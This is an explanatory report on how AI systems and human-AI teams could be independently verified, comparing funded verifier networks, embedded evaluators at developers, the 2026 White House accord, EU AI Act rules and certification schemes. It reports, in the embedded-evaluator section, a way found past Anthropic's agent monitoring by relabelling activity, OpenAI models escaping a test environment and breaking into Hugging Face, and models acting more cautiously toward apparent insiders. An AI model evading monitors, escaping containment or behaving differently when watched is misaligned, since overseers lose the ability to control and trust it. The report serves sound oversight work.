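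The office can now correct the problem, dispute the finding, or both. Suppose it requires a second caseworker to confirm every refusal. The verifier draws a fresh sample and finds 12 wrong refusals in 500, or 2.4%, which meets the limit. But the verifier must also check whether the change has made related errors more common. Busy caseworkers might have started approving doubtful claims to avoid the extra step, and a retest of refusals alone would miss the rise in wrong approvals.

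The office might instead argue that a local rule made 11 of the 25 refusals correct, which would lower its original rate to 2.8%. A panel of one or more other verifiers would review the dispute at the reserve's expense. Any remaining disagreement would stay visible in the record.

The fund administrator never needs to see the findings. It pays the verifier for completing agreed stages, such as collecting the data and delivering the final assessment, provided that certified people did the work and followed the plan. The verifier earns nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

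### Who receives which report

The office and the designation body receive the full findings on the office's own system, and a regulator or court can see the full record if the office needs to take corrective action. The developer learns how its model performed in the office without receiving the office's confidential information, and the office learns how the model performed on its claims without receiving the developer's trade secrets. An insurer gets the findings on deployment and use. The arbitration authority and the review panel see only the parts relevant to the dispute before them.

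Standards bodies, validation institutions and legislators receive anonymous results combined from many evaluations. If ten benefits offices had the same trouble with out-of-date register data, the standards body could require verifiers to test for it. The public also gets these combined results, along with a statement of each evaluation's boundary, overall result and limitations.

This arrangement serves claimants worst. A tenant could learn from the public statement that 2.4% of refusals in the sample were wrong, but not whether their own was among them. The verifier would know which of the 500 refusals it rechecked were wrong. Kalkar and colleagues provide for corrective action in general, but they do not describe how those claimants would hear about the error. Requiring the office to reopen every wrong refusal the verifier finds would fill this gap with little extra work.

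### When the records are missing

A verifier must be free to conclude that the evidence is insufficient. Suppose the office can find only 400 of the 500 files in the sample, and 8 of them contain wrong refusals. That is 2%, which is below the 3% limit. But the full sample meets the limit only if the 100 missing files contain no more than 7 wrong refusals, and nobody knows whether they do. If the verifier had to say pass or fail, it might pass the office based on the 2%, which would give offices a reason to lose files that contain wrong refusals.

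Kalkar and colleagues want the report to list what passed, what failed and what the verifier could not assess for lack of information. Failing every office with missing records would be harsh, because often the office has never collected the data, and sometimes the records belong to the developer.

They argue that this stops companies from gaming the evaluation by withholding evidence. It does stop them from passing that way, but an office that expects to fail would still prefer "insufficient evidence" to "fail". Because the evaluation reports findings rather than a verdict, the regulator decides the consequences. If the regulator lets the software run for another year after an inconclusive report, the office still benefits from losing files. Setting a deadline for producing the records, and treating missing records as a failure after that, would remove most of the temptation.

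### The clearinghouse, the eight conditions and an older blueprint

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a more compact arrangement. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, assign them to audits, support new auditing firms and finance the system through an industry fee. The memo mainly concerns testing models before release, so the audits it proposes would provide little information about a benefits office.

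The fee is voluntary, which could make the clearinghouse easier to set up, but the developers with the most to hide have the least reason to join. The clearinghouse also combines accreditation, funding and assignment, so there are fewer bodies to build and fewer handovers between them. If it accredits a poor auditor, though, it will keep sending that auditor work unless it admits its own mistake. The proposal from Kalkar and colleagues is closer to this than it first appears, because it would house the fund administrator inside the designation body, although with separate governance.

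Garcia and Siegel Singh favour private auditors partly because they expect federal agencies to become less neutral and less expert. They blame two Supreme Court decisions: *Loper Bright*, which ended the courts' deference to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Yet their clearinghouse would be federal and under direct government oversight. An episode from November 2026 suggests this is a real weakness. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the White House had begun receiving informal reports from officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, which is supposed to be independent. Two federal proposals would have that department license verifiers.

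Kalkar and colleagues therefore leave open the possibility of a designation body outside government. They cite ABET, a US nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees through expert peer review. A private body would be better protected from a change of administration, but it would need a statute to collect compulsory fees or demand access to a developer's files. Someone would also still have to appoint its board.

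The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) sets out eight conditions for effective third-party assessment, which can be used to test such schemes. Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva write that a badly built system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The law reached deployers, as Kalkar and colleagues want, and still achieved little. The evaluation boundary must therefore include whatever causes the wrong refusals, as well as the office.

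Kalkar and colleagues also discuss the Center's worry about a "monoculture" of evaluators who share social circles and ideas about risk with the developers' staff. Separate institutions offer limited protection if the same small group of people works in all of them.

Raji and colleagues had described many parts of the network four years earlier. They warned that if a company selects and pays its auditor, sets the scope and access, and faces little follow-up, the audit may be no different in practice from one the company does itself. They recommended an oversight board for auditors, a registry of audit results, and either a central fund for audits or a regulator that chooses the auditor. As an example of how to give auditors access, they cited NIST's facial recognition tests, in which companies provide their models through an interface without handing them over.

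They gave outsiders a larger role, however. In their plan, anyone could report harm from an algorithm to a national incident system, and the reports would help determine whom to audit. Some evidence supports this approach, since complaints about nursing homes predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But residents of low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain about problems such as bad streets, so a benefits regulator that relied on complaints might overlook the offices whose claimants are least able to complain. It would be sensible to use complaints to add offices to the audit list and choose the rest at random.

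Raji and colleagues would also let journalists, law firms and public-interest groups qualify as auditors, since uninvited outsiders made many of the most important discoveries about harmful algorithms. They preferred accreditation by a professional body to government licences, because licensing tends to reduce the supply of a service and there is only mixed evidence that it improves quality. Kalkar and colleagues would adjust their requirements for small verifiers, but a journalist would still struggle to provide certified staff, security clearance and an approved plan, so their network would need to allow investigations that nobody assigned.

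### Where the network could stall

Four of the nine roles in the table have no holder: the certifier, the fund administrator, the arbitration authority and the review panel. Another three (validation, designation and verification) have candidates who lack a mandate or have not started. Kalkar and colleagues would phase in the requirements. The designation body would at first check expertise and quality management, and would require validated methods only once researchers had produced some. That is sensible, but several roles depend on one another. Verifiers need certified staff, the certifier needs an accreditor of its own, and the panel needs several designated verifiers to draw on.

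Even a complete network could be slow. The authors do not say how long each step may take. Suppose that bidding takes four weeks, the review of access requests three, testing six, the office's reply four and retesting three. The process would then take 20 weeks, even without disputes. Leading AI companies release a new model about every two months, so the developer might have changed the underlying model twice before the report appeared. Each change would call for a reassessment. The office could freeze its version during the evaluation, but it might then have to run software with known faults. A quicker procedure for small updates seems essential.

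Verifiers must list the evidence they need when they bid, before they have seen which records the office keeps. If the winning bidder then finds that nobody logged the overturned recommendations, it has to change its plan, and the designation body must review any change to the scope or budget. A short scoping visit before bidding, paid for by the fund, would prevent some of these delays.

Deadlock is most likely where there are few verifiers. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five. If a state had five, and two had conflicts of interest and another had carried out the original evaluation, only two would remain to review a disputed finding. Both would be judging a competitor that might later sit on a panel judging them. The fund administrator would choose both the original verifier and the panel, and it might not want the panel to find that it had chosen the verifier badly.

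The designation body is another weak point because it holds several powers in a network meant to divide them. It approves verifiers, rules on whether their requests are proportionate, reviews their work, receives every full report and houses the fund. Anyone who captured it would control much of the network. Governing the fund separately helps, and requiring an outside audit of the body's decisions would also help.

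The authors also have an interest in the outcome. All four are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, two with Humane Intelligence and two with Civitaas Insights, and two of them organise a university project that provides shared testing methods. Organisations like these could receive evaluation work or grants from the fund. Their interest does not refute the design, which would bar applicants from voting on awards, but it is a reason for legislators and deployers to scrutinise the parts that create work for evaluators.

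The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has written its own independence guidelines. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the guidelines' employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that they cannot deal with an evaluator's fear of losing future access after an unfavourable report. If a fund assigned evaluators, that fear would ease, because the company would no longer decide whom to invite back. The network would still need a rule on job offers made during an evaluation.

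Nobody has tried the whole network, but researchers have tried the kind of examination at its centre. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, applied an assurance framework to a public agency's tool for allocating housing resources and interviewed six experts about the framework. They report early evidence that the framework is usable in different organisations and can find problems specific to a system. This suggests that outsiders can usefully examine an AI system in a public agency, but it does not show whether separate funding, arbitration and review would make the findings more reliable.

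A city could copy parts of the design without waiting for new institutions. Its audit department, rather than the benefits office, could choose the verifier. The city could also put the test plan on record before testing, allow an inconclusive result and publish the limits of the finding. Getting the developer's records would be harder. Without a law requiring the developer to share them, the city would have to secure access in the purchase contract, before it knew what a verifier would need to see.

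## Verifiers hired by the company: what they see and may publish

Nearly all outside evaluators of AI have to bargain with developers for access, as does a city that wants a developer's records. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe a model uninvited may lose access or face legal threats. The network that Kalkar and colleagues propose would end this dependence. Others would work within it now by getting developers to invite evaluators in on better terms.

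### The case for inviting evaluators in

In March 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent one person to work at Anthropic for three weeks. Anthropic uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in its research and engineering, and other software monitors them. METR's evaluator found a way past this monitoring. The software checked only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and hid it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's systems. Another bug left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours of hearing about it.

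*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) bases much of its argument on this pilot. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the same access as an employee to internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in the company's offices. Most earlier outside evaluations tested a model through a remote interface, and no questions to the model would have exposed the labelling flaw.

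The company can also show more, at less risk, to an evaluator who works in its building. A remote evaluator needs login credentials that a thief could use, in the worst case to steal the model itself. An evaluator on site, using a company laptop, can see the same material without taking it away. Staff may also mention, in conversation, worries they have not raised with their managers. An evaluator who stays can keep up as the developer constantly changes its models, their permissions and the software that monitors them.

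Charnock and colleagues point to older industries with resident inspectors. US slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present, the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and the main bank regulator keeps staff inside banks with assets above $500 billion. These precedents support having inspectors on site but offer little support for letting the company choose them, because the government sends these inspectors and a company that dislikes their findings cannot ask for different ones.

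The best argument for invited evaluators is that they can start now. California's scheme for designating verifiers does not have to be in place until January 2028, and nobody has set up a pooled fund. An invited evaluator needs a contract, a security check and a place to work. According to Brundage (2026), outsiders currently have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. If evaluators turned down every invitation with imperfect terms, only the developers' own staff would be checking those claims. Legislators also learn from early assessments what access to demand, because nobody could have written a rule about the labelling flaw before METR found it.

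### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord on safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord has four layers: technical controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* reports that the signatories called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms more critically as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

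The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies only "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

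The auditor arrives up to a month before the company has to finish writing the standards for the audit. The company also picks the auditor and supplies the board committee. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could give four evaluators a year's access and the right to publish, while another could pay the consultants who designed its controls to spend a week reading its policies. On 31 December both could say they had hired an external auditor. Her objection holds even though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter qualifications.

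Because the deadlines are public, journalists and legislators can check them, and a company that has hired no verifier by New Year will have trouble hiding it. But the accord covers how developers control their models, so a benefits office could buy software from all six signatories and learn nothing from their audits about its caseworkers.

### Employee-like access

Anthropic's plans go further than the accord. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, its chief executive, published an essay urging developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies so that outsiders could verify the slowdown, and he committed Anthropic to hosting them whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would have desks, company laptops, continuing access and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk teams, and they could publish their findings. Anthropic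 could redact material that was commercially or security-sensitive, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but it could not redact a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access too. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic also partnered with the consulting firm Accenture to create what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice.

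Charnock and colleagues propose working terms for these promises. Evaluators would examine, at a minimum, how a developer monitors its own AI agents, what stops those agents from exceeding their permissions, and whether its models behave as intended during training and use. They would get the same access as staff who do similar work, and the company would have to explain any refusal to them. Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The company would publish its response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation, and a named senior employee would be accountable for that response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board, or eventually to a government body. METR's report on its March pilot describes no such route for unresolved concerns, so it is unclear what METR could have done if Anthropic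 had declined to fix the flaws.

They also discuss an exit clause, under which a developer could block publication but would still have to disclose that the assessment took place. This might persuade nervous companies to take part, but it would also distort the public record. Suppose evaluators find serious flaws in four of ten assessments, and the developers block three of those four reports. The public would see seven reports, only one of them bad. The duty to disclose is important because readers would at least know that three reports were missing. Charnock and colleagues ultimately want guarantees that developers cannot block publication at all.

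Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician interviewed in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, says he has audited about 30 AI companies. He agrees that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he expects embedded auditors, who have a desk and a badge and go to the Friday drinks, to become friends with the staff they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, called embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

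Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, having colleagues outside the company review their findings, and making evaluators wait before they take a job with a developer. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before they can accept pay from a bank they have supervised. Evaluators are embedded so that they get to know the company's systems, and with rotation each new evaluator has to learn those systems from the beginning. Outside review seems better because the embedded evaluator keeps that knowledge, and the reviewer can be someone who has never met the staff.

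Models may also behave differently with insiders. Krywko reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be working for. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length with employees of AI companies. An embedded evaluator who uses a staff account might therefore see better behaviour than a customer would, so someone still needs to test the model through an ordinary account.

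### The Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio, an evaluator that follows the standard, does not let developers redact its results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. It withholds hazardous biological information and protected intellectual property, but discloses whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions. In 2026 the Forum also published minimum conditions for embedded evaluators. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, these evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer and any reward that depends on the findings.

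Together these are a fair test of the arrangements so far, and the accord fails it. An auditor with large consulting contracts from the developer it audits could meet the accord's requirements but not the Forum's.

Anthropic's embedding plan does much better because it bans redacting a finding merely for being unfavourable, which closely matches SecureBio's rule. The doubt is about "commercially sensitive" material, which could cover almost anything a developer knows about its own models. Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". OpenAI's promise of employee-like access does not by itself meet the Forum's conditions, because evaluators can see everything and still lack the right to publish it.

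Consulting firms such as Accenture earn fees by helping clients adopt AI. If a significant part of Accenture's income depends on Anthropic's goodwill or on selling Anthropic's products, the partnership would fail the condition on commercial ties, however good the individual evaluators were. Accenture could still do useful work for Anthropic, but readers should treat it as a contractor's report.

### What evaluators have managed to publish

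Evaluators who depend on a company for access have still published criticism of it. Anthropic gave METR non-public material to review its February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that claim. However, METR assessed the company's written argument, not its systems at work.

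A harder case came after OpenAI's models escaped from a restricted environment during internal testing in July 2026 and broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate the models' behaviour. Their on-site visit was planned for two days but lasted six, as the investigators asked how OpenAI had put together the data they were reading and requested fuller transcripts.

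The investigators still faced serious limits, which Charnock and colleagues list. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public, except an agreed description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The published report explained the access limits and the significance of the redactions, as the Forum would want. But the redaction term was broad enough to let OpenAI remove unfavourable findings, whether or not it did.

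*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) also reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits to run its AI agents, which OpenAI provided free, and that it used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. The size of the investigation therefore depended on the company under investigation, which could offer fewer credits next time, even though the credits were not payment for a particular answer. If models in the same family share blind spots, one may overlook the same things in another's transcripts. Running a sample of the transcripts through an unrelated developer's model, and having people read some of them, would be a sensible check.

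Kalkar and colleagues, citing a Reuters report of 13 October, write that tensions over publishing findings were already threatening the independence of the embedded evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI had made their commitments the month before.

A verifier's report can leave out evidence even when developers have no veto. METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report*, which includes findings from the March pilot. It did not need the companies' approval to publish, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission.

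There can be good reasons to leave details out. A full description of a flaw in a monitoring system, for instance, could help someone get past it. But a rule against hiding unfavourable findings doesn't guarantee that the evidence for them is published, so readers may have to take the evaluator's word. If another evaluator saw the same material and disagreed, outsiders could not tell who was right.

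One remedy is to have a second evaluator, chosen by neither the developer nor the first evaluator, read the full version on site, including the withheld evidence, and publish a short statement on whether that evidence supports the conclusions. The evidence itself would stay confidential. Kalkar and colleagues' proposals for binding arbitration and tiered reports serve a similar purpose, but until such measures exist, the developer will often make the final decision about what is too sensitive to publish.

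### The records that workplaces hold

All the evidence so far concerns developers and their models, and the company-hired arrangements do not cover other workplaces. The accord's auditors will monitor model safety, METR examined how Anthropic and OpenAI run their own agents, and Charnock and colleagues limit their detailed proposals to AI use inside developers. An evaluator embedded at Anthropic may therefore never see how people in other jobs, such as caseworkers, work with AI.

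Developers' engineers form human-AI teams with their agents, and an embedded evaluator could learn a good deal about how well those engineers supervise the agents. But a software engineer checking an agent's code does very different work from a caseworker deciding 25 housing claims a day.

The most important evidence about the caseworkers is the office's record of recommendations and overrides, but the total number of overrides doesn't show how well they did. In the benefits office described at the beginning, the software gets 950 of 1,000 recommendations right. Suppose the log shows that caseworkers overturned 40. If they caught 30 of the 50 bad recommendations and wrongly overturned 10 good ones, the final decisions contain 30 errors. If they caught 5 and wrongly overturned 35, the final decisions contain 80. A verifier could tell which happened by rechecking the 40 overturned claims, but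 only if the office had kept the recommendation, the caseworker's decision and the documents behind it for each claim.

The methods of an embedded assessment would work well for human-AI teams too. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to combine direct tests of systems, conversations with staff and internal documents, so that each can expose gaps in the others. In the benefits office, the written policy might allow caseworkers to overturn any recommendation, while the log contains almost no overturned recommendations from after four in the afternoon. Talking to the caseworkers would probably explain why. Because people behave differently when watched, the verifier should also look at decisions from before the visit.

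The office would have less reason than a developer to invite a verifier. It has no frontier model to promote, and if the verifier finds a thousand wrongful refusals, the city may have to repay the claimants. Charnock and colleagues see the same problem among developers, where organisations that accept voluntary scrutiny expose themselves to legal and reputational risk that others avoid by refusing.

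Michigan's unemployment agency is an example of what can happen when an office keeps poor records and nobody can force it to improve them. The agency introduced its fraud-detection system, MiDAS, in October 2013. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how the system worked. MiDAS compared claimants' records with employers' filings and federal databases, and sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. If the person did not respond within ten days or chose the wrong answer, the system issued a finding of fraud. It added a penalty of up to four times the benefits received and began taking the money from wages and tax refunds without a prior hearing. No human took part in these decisions until August 2015.

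So for nearly two years there was no human-AI team to verify. A record of who decided each case would have shown this, because the caseworker's entry would have been blank every time. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 fraud findings and found that 93% involved no fraud.

The agency did not hire the Auditor General, and that independence was valuable, but the agency's poor records still impeded state audits. An independent auditor with no records to examine is in much the same position as one whom the company invited and then refused access.

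Some of the fullest evidence came from lawsuits instead. One group of claimants sued the private contractors who designed and built MiDAS. Their case produced the most extensive record of documents and testimony of the three MiDAS cases that *Barriers to Evidence* describes. It settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared among four people. A class action against the agency, covering about 3,000 claimants, settled in 2024 for $20 million. Courts can force an organisation to hand over its records, but these cases ended about a decade after the system began accusing people.

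### Access by right

The European Union's Digital Services Act is a quicker way to compel access, although it applies to a different industry. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national authority for data held by online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can protect the data and commit to publishing their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well the company deals with those risks.

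If the authority approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to object, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that providing them would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must then propose another way of giving access. The authority makes the final decision, including on what is secret, and the company cannot choose a more sympathetic researcher.

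This article does not cover a benefits office, even one in an EU city, because the office is not a large platform. The last column of the table sketches what a similar right might look like for such an office.

| | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Researchers under the Digital Services Act | A possible right for the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who lets them in | The company | A national authority, after vetting them | A regulator or the city's audit department |
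| What they can examine | Internal systems, staff and documents | Data relevant to systemic risks | Recommendations, overrides, appeals and the files behind them |
| Who settles a dispute over secrets | The company decides what to redact, within limits it has set | The authority | The regulator, with claimants' files staying on the office's own system |
| Publication | Evaluators publish, subject to redaction | Researchers must publish | Error rates and limitations, without personal details |
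| What it covers | A developer | Large platforms and search engines | A human-AI team in use |

Unlike an embedded evaluator's access, the researchers' right covers only data, not conversations with staff. A verifier with only the benefits office's data could see that caseworkers rarely overturned a recommendation, but would have to guess whether they lacked time, training or the confidence to disagree. A law for workplaces should therefore let the verifier interview caseworkers without their managers present.

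The law would also need to require offices to keep records. A platform can object that it does not have the data a researcher wants, and many benefits offices could truthfully say the same about their overrides. If verifiers had a right to see the log but offices had no duty to keep one, the least careful offices would be the hardest to examine.

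## Public regulators and accredited certifiers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, will require developers to build high-risk systems that log events automatically, and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists some uses that affect access to essential public services as high-risk, including deciding who is eligible for benefits. A benefits office in an EU city that uses AI for these decisions will therefore have to keep its logs, even if it doesn't want a verifier to see them.

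Remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, is the only use for which the Act requires the log to identify the people who checked the result. The claims assistant's log could therefore record every recommendation but omit what the caseworker did with it. A technical standard could close this gap by adding overturned recommendations to the events a system must log.

### The case for public law

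A public regulator can inspect an office or a developer without being invited, because nobody can opt out of the law. Offices can ignore California's IVOs, however, and developers can stop inviting an evaluator whose last report was embarrassing.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets out the powers that the Commission's AI Office has over the companies it supervises. Its inspectors can enter premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, although they may need a judge's permission first. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data and explain its systems. A company that refuses to cooperate can face penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. METR's investigators at OpenAI had none of these powers.

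Certifiers are also supervised. In EU product law, a national authority designates independent organisations, called *notified bodies*, to check products before sale. The authority examines each body's competence and independence, monitors it and can withdraw the designation. Kalkar and colleagues give this supervisory role to a designation body, and Europe has decades of experience with it in other industries.

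Developers usually choose and pay their notified body, but the amendments create an exception. When a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside check, the Commission chooses the notified body and the developer pays. The exception will cover few systems, but it is rare for a developer to pay a private verifier that someone else chose.

Public law also provides appeals. A developer can contest a notified body's decision, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the AI Office's fines. Claimants, who do badly under most of the other proposals, can complain to a regulator and ask the office that decided against them to explain the AI's role in the decision.

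These powers are weaker when a public office deploys the system. Each EU country decides whether to fine its own public bodies under the Act, so a city might break the rules without being fined. Supervision can also be divided. If the city buys its assistant from a company that built both the assistant and the underlying model, the AI Office supervises the company while a national authority supervises the city. The two regulators must cooperate, but a wrongful refusal often results from the software and the caseworker together, and each regulator could blame the part it doesn't supervise.

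### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Developers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias. For most remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

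Under Article 26, which covers deployers, the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. As a public body, it must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and describe its oversight arrangements.

Article 14 comes much closer to addressing a human-AI team than the American laws on frontier developers do, but it is mostly about what the overseer is *able* to do. Suppose the claims assistant displays a warning about over-reliance, gives a reason for each recommendation and has a large button marked "overturn". Its developer would have a good case for compliance, but caseworkers with 25 claims a day might still catch only 5 of the 50 bad recommendations.

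The Act requires the developer to state the system's accuracy, which is *a* in the formula for the office's accuracy, but it does not explicitly require anyone to measure *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that caseworkers catch. A regulator could reasonably argue that oversight that catches a tenth of the errors is not effective, but it would have to collect the evidence itself.

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14, but they weakened a related rule on training. Developers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still contains the stricter requirement that overseers be competent.

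### Who needs an outside check

According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are the only ones on the Act's list of high-risk uses that can require assessment by a notified body. The developer of a benefits assistant checks its own system, puts the CE mark on it and signs a declaration. In ISO/IEC terms, that is a first-party declaration, and the office's assessment of fundamental rights is another first-party check.

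| System | Who checks it before use | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits assistant, or software that screens job applicants | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk biometric system | A notified body, unless the developer fully applies the official standards and chooses to check the system itself | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that is a safety component of a medical device, or is itself the device | Whoever must check the device under medical device law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
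| AI that is a safety component of machinery | Whoever must check the machine under machinery law, which will get its own AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in aircraft or air traffic control | Aviation regulators, under aviation law | When aviation rules incorporate the requirements |

The dates in the table are later than the original ones, and systems already in use have longer to comply. If the city installs its assistant before December 2027 and the developer doesn't significantly change the design, the high-risk rules may not apply to it until 2 August 2030, the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.

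A notified body might not be good at testing the office anyway. The amendments introduce codes that define which systems each body may assess. The codes distinguish products, kinds of biometric system, and technologies such as software that processes text or images, generative AI and AI agents. None of them covers measuring how people use a system, so a body could be qualified for generative AI without ever having watched a caseworker use it.

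### The missing standards

The Act describes its requirements in general terms and leaves the details to *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Regulators presume that a system complies with the law if it follows the relevant standard. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on how developers manage quality. The rest, including the one on human oversight, were still in development.

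This was one of the main reasons for postponing the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mostly bought itself time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and the delay doesn't change that. The delay also doesn't add a test of the human-AI team, so someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same criticism.

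The delay still seems defensible if the standards bodies use it well. A standard on human oversight could require developers to test their systems with realistic users and report how many errors the users catch. If the standard only requires certain buttons and warnings, the delay will have done little for claimants.

### Certificates for management systems

Organisations can already get certified against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems, which are an organisation's procedures for handling AI. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it, so the benefits office could seek a certificate.

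An auditor would check whether the office identifies risks, assesses the effects of its AI on people, sets objectives, monitors its performance and corrects problems. These certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI and how they set the length of an audit. An accreditation body can use it to decide which certifiers are competent.

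Now suppose the office aims for no more than 3% of its refusals to be wrong, and its own check finds that 6% are. A manager records the failure, orders more training and schedules another check. The auditor sees a management system working as intended and renews the certificate. If the office refuses 5,000 claims a year, about 300 of those refusals are still wrong.

The office also chose the limit. Another office could set it at 10% and hold the same certificate, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum error rate for benefits decisions. To prevent confusion about what has been certified, the general rules for certifiers of management systems forbid clients to put the certification mark on a product.

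The certificate has some value for verification, because an office that logs its errors and assigns someone to investigate them is much easier to test than one that does neither.

### How aviation defines a team

Aviation has gone further than any other industry in defining human-AI teaming for certification. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance that sorts AI systems into levels by how much authority they have. The table's last column applies these levels to the benefits office.

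| Level | Who decides and acts | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | The person decides and acts, with better information | Software highlights missing documents |
| 1B, cognitive assistance | The person decides and acts, with help in choosing | Software recommends approval or refusal |
| 2A, cooperation | The system takes some actions under a fixed division of tasks, and the person can override it | Software pays simple claims, and a caseworker can reverse the payments |
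| 2B, collaboration | The person and the system share a goal and can redistribute tasks as they work | A caseworker and the software pass parts of a difficult claim back and forth |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system decides and acts while a person monitors it remotely | A supervisor watches a dashboard and can step in |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | The system decides and acts alone | Michigan's MiDAS before August 2015 |

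EASA uses the term "human-AI teaming" only for Level 2, where the system can act as well as advise. The claims assistant is at Level 1B, so EASA wouldn't call it and the caseworker a team. Level 1B can still be unsafe, because a caseworker who accepts every recommendation has in effect handed the decision to the assistant.

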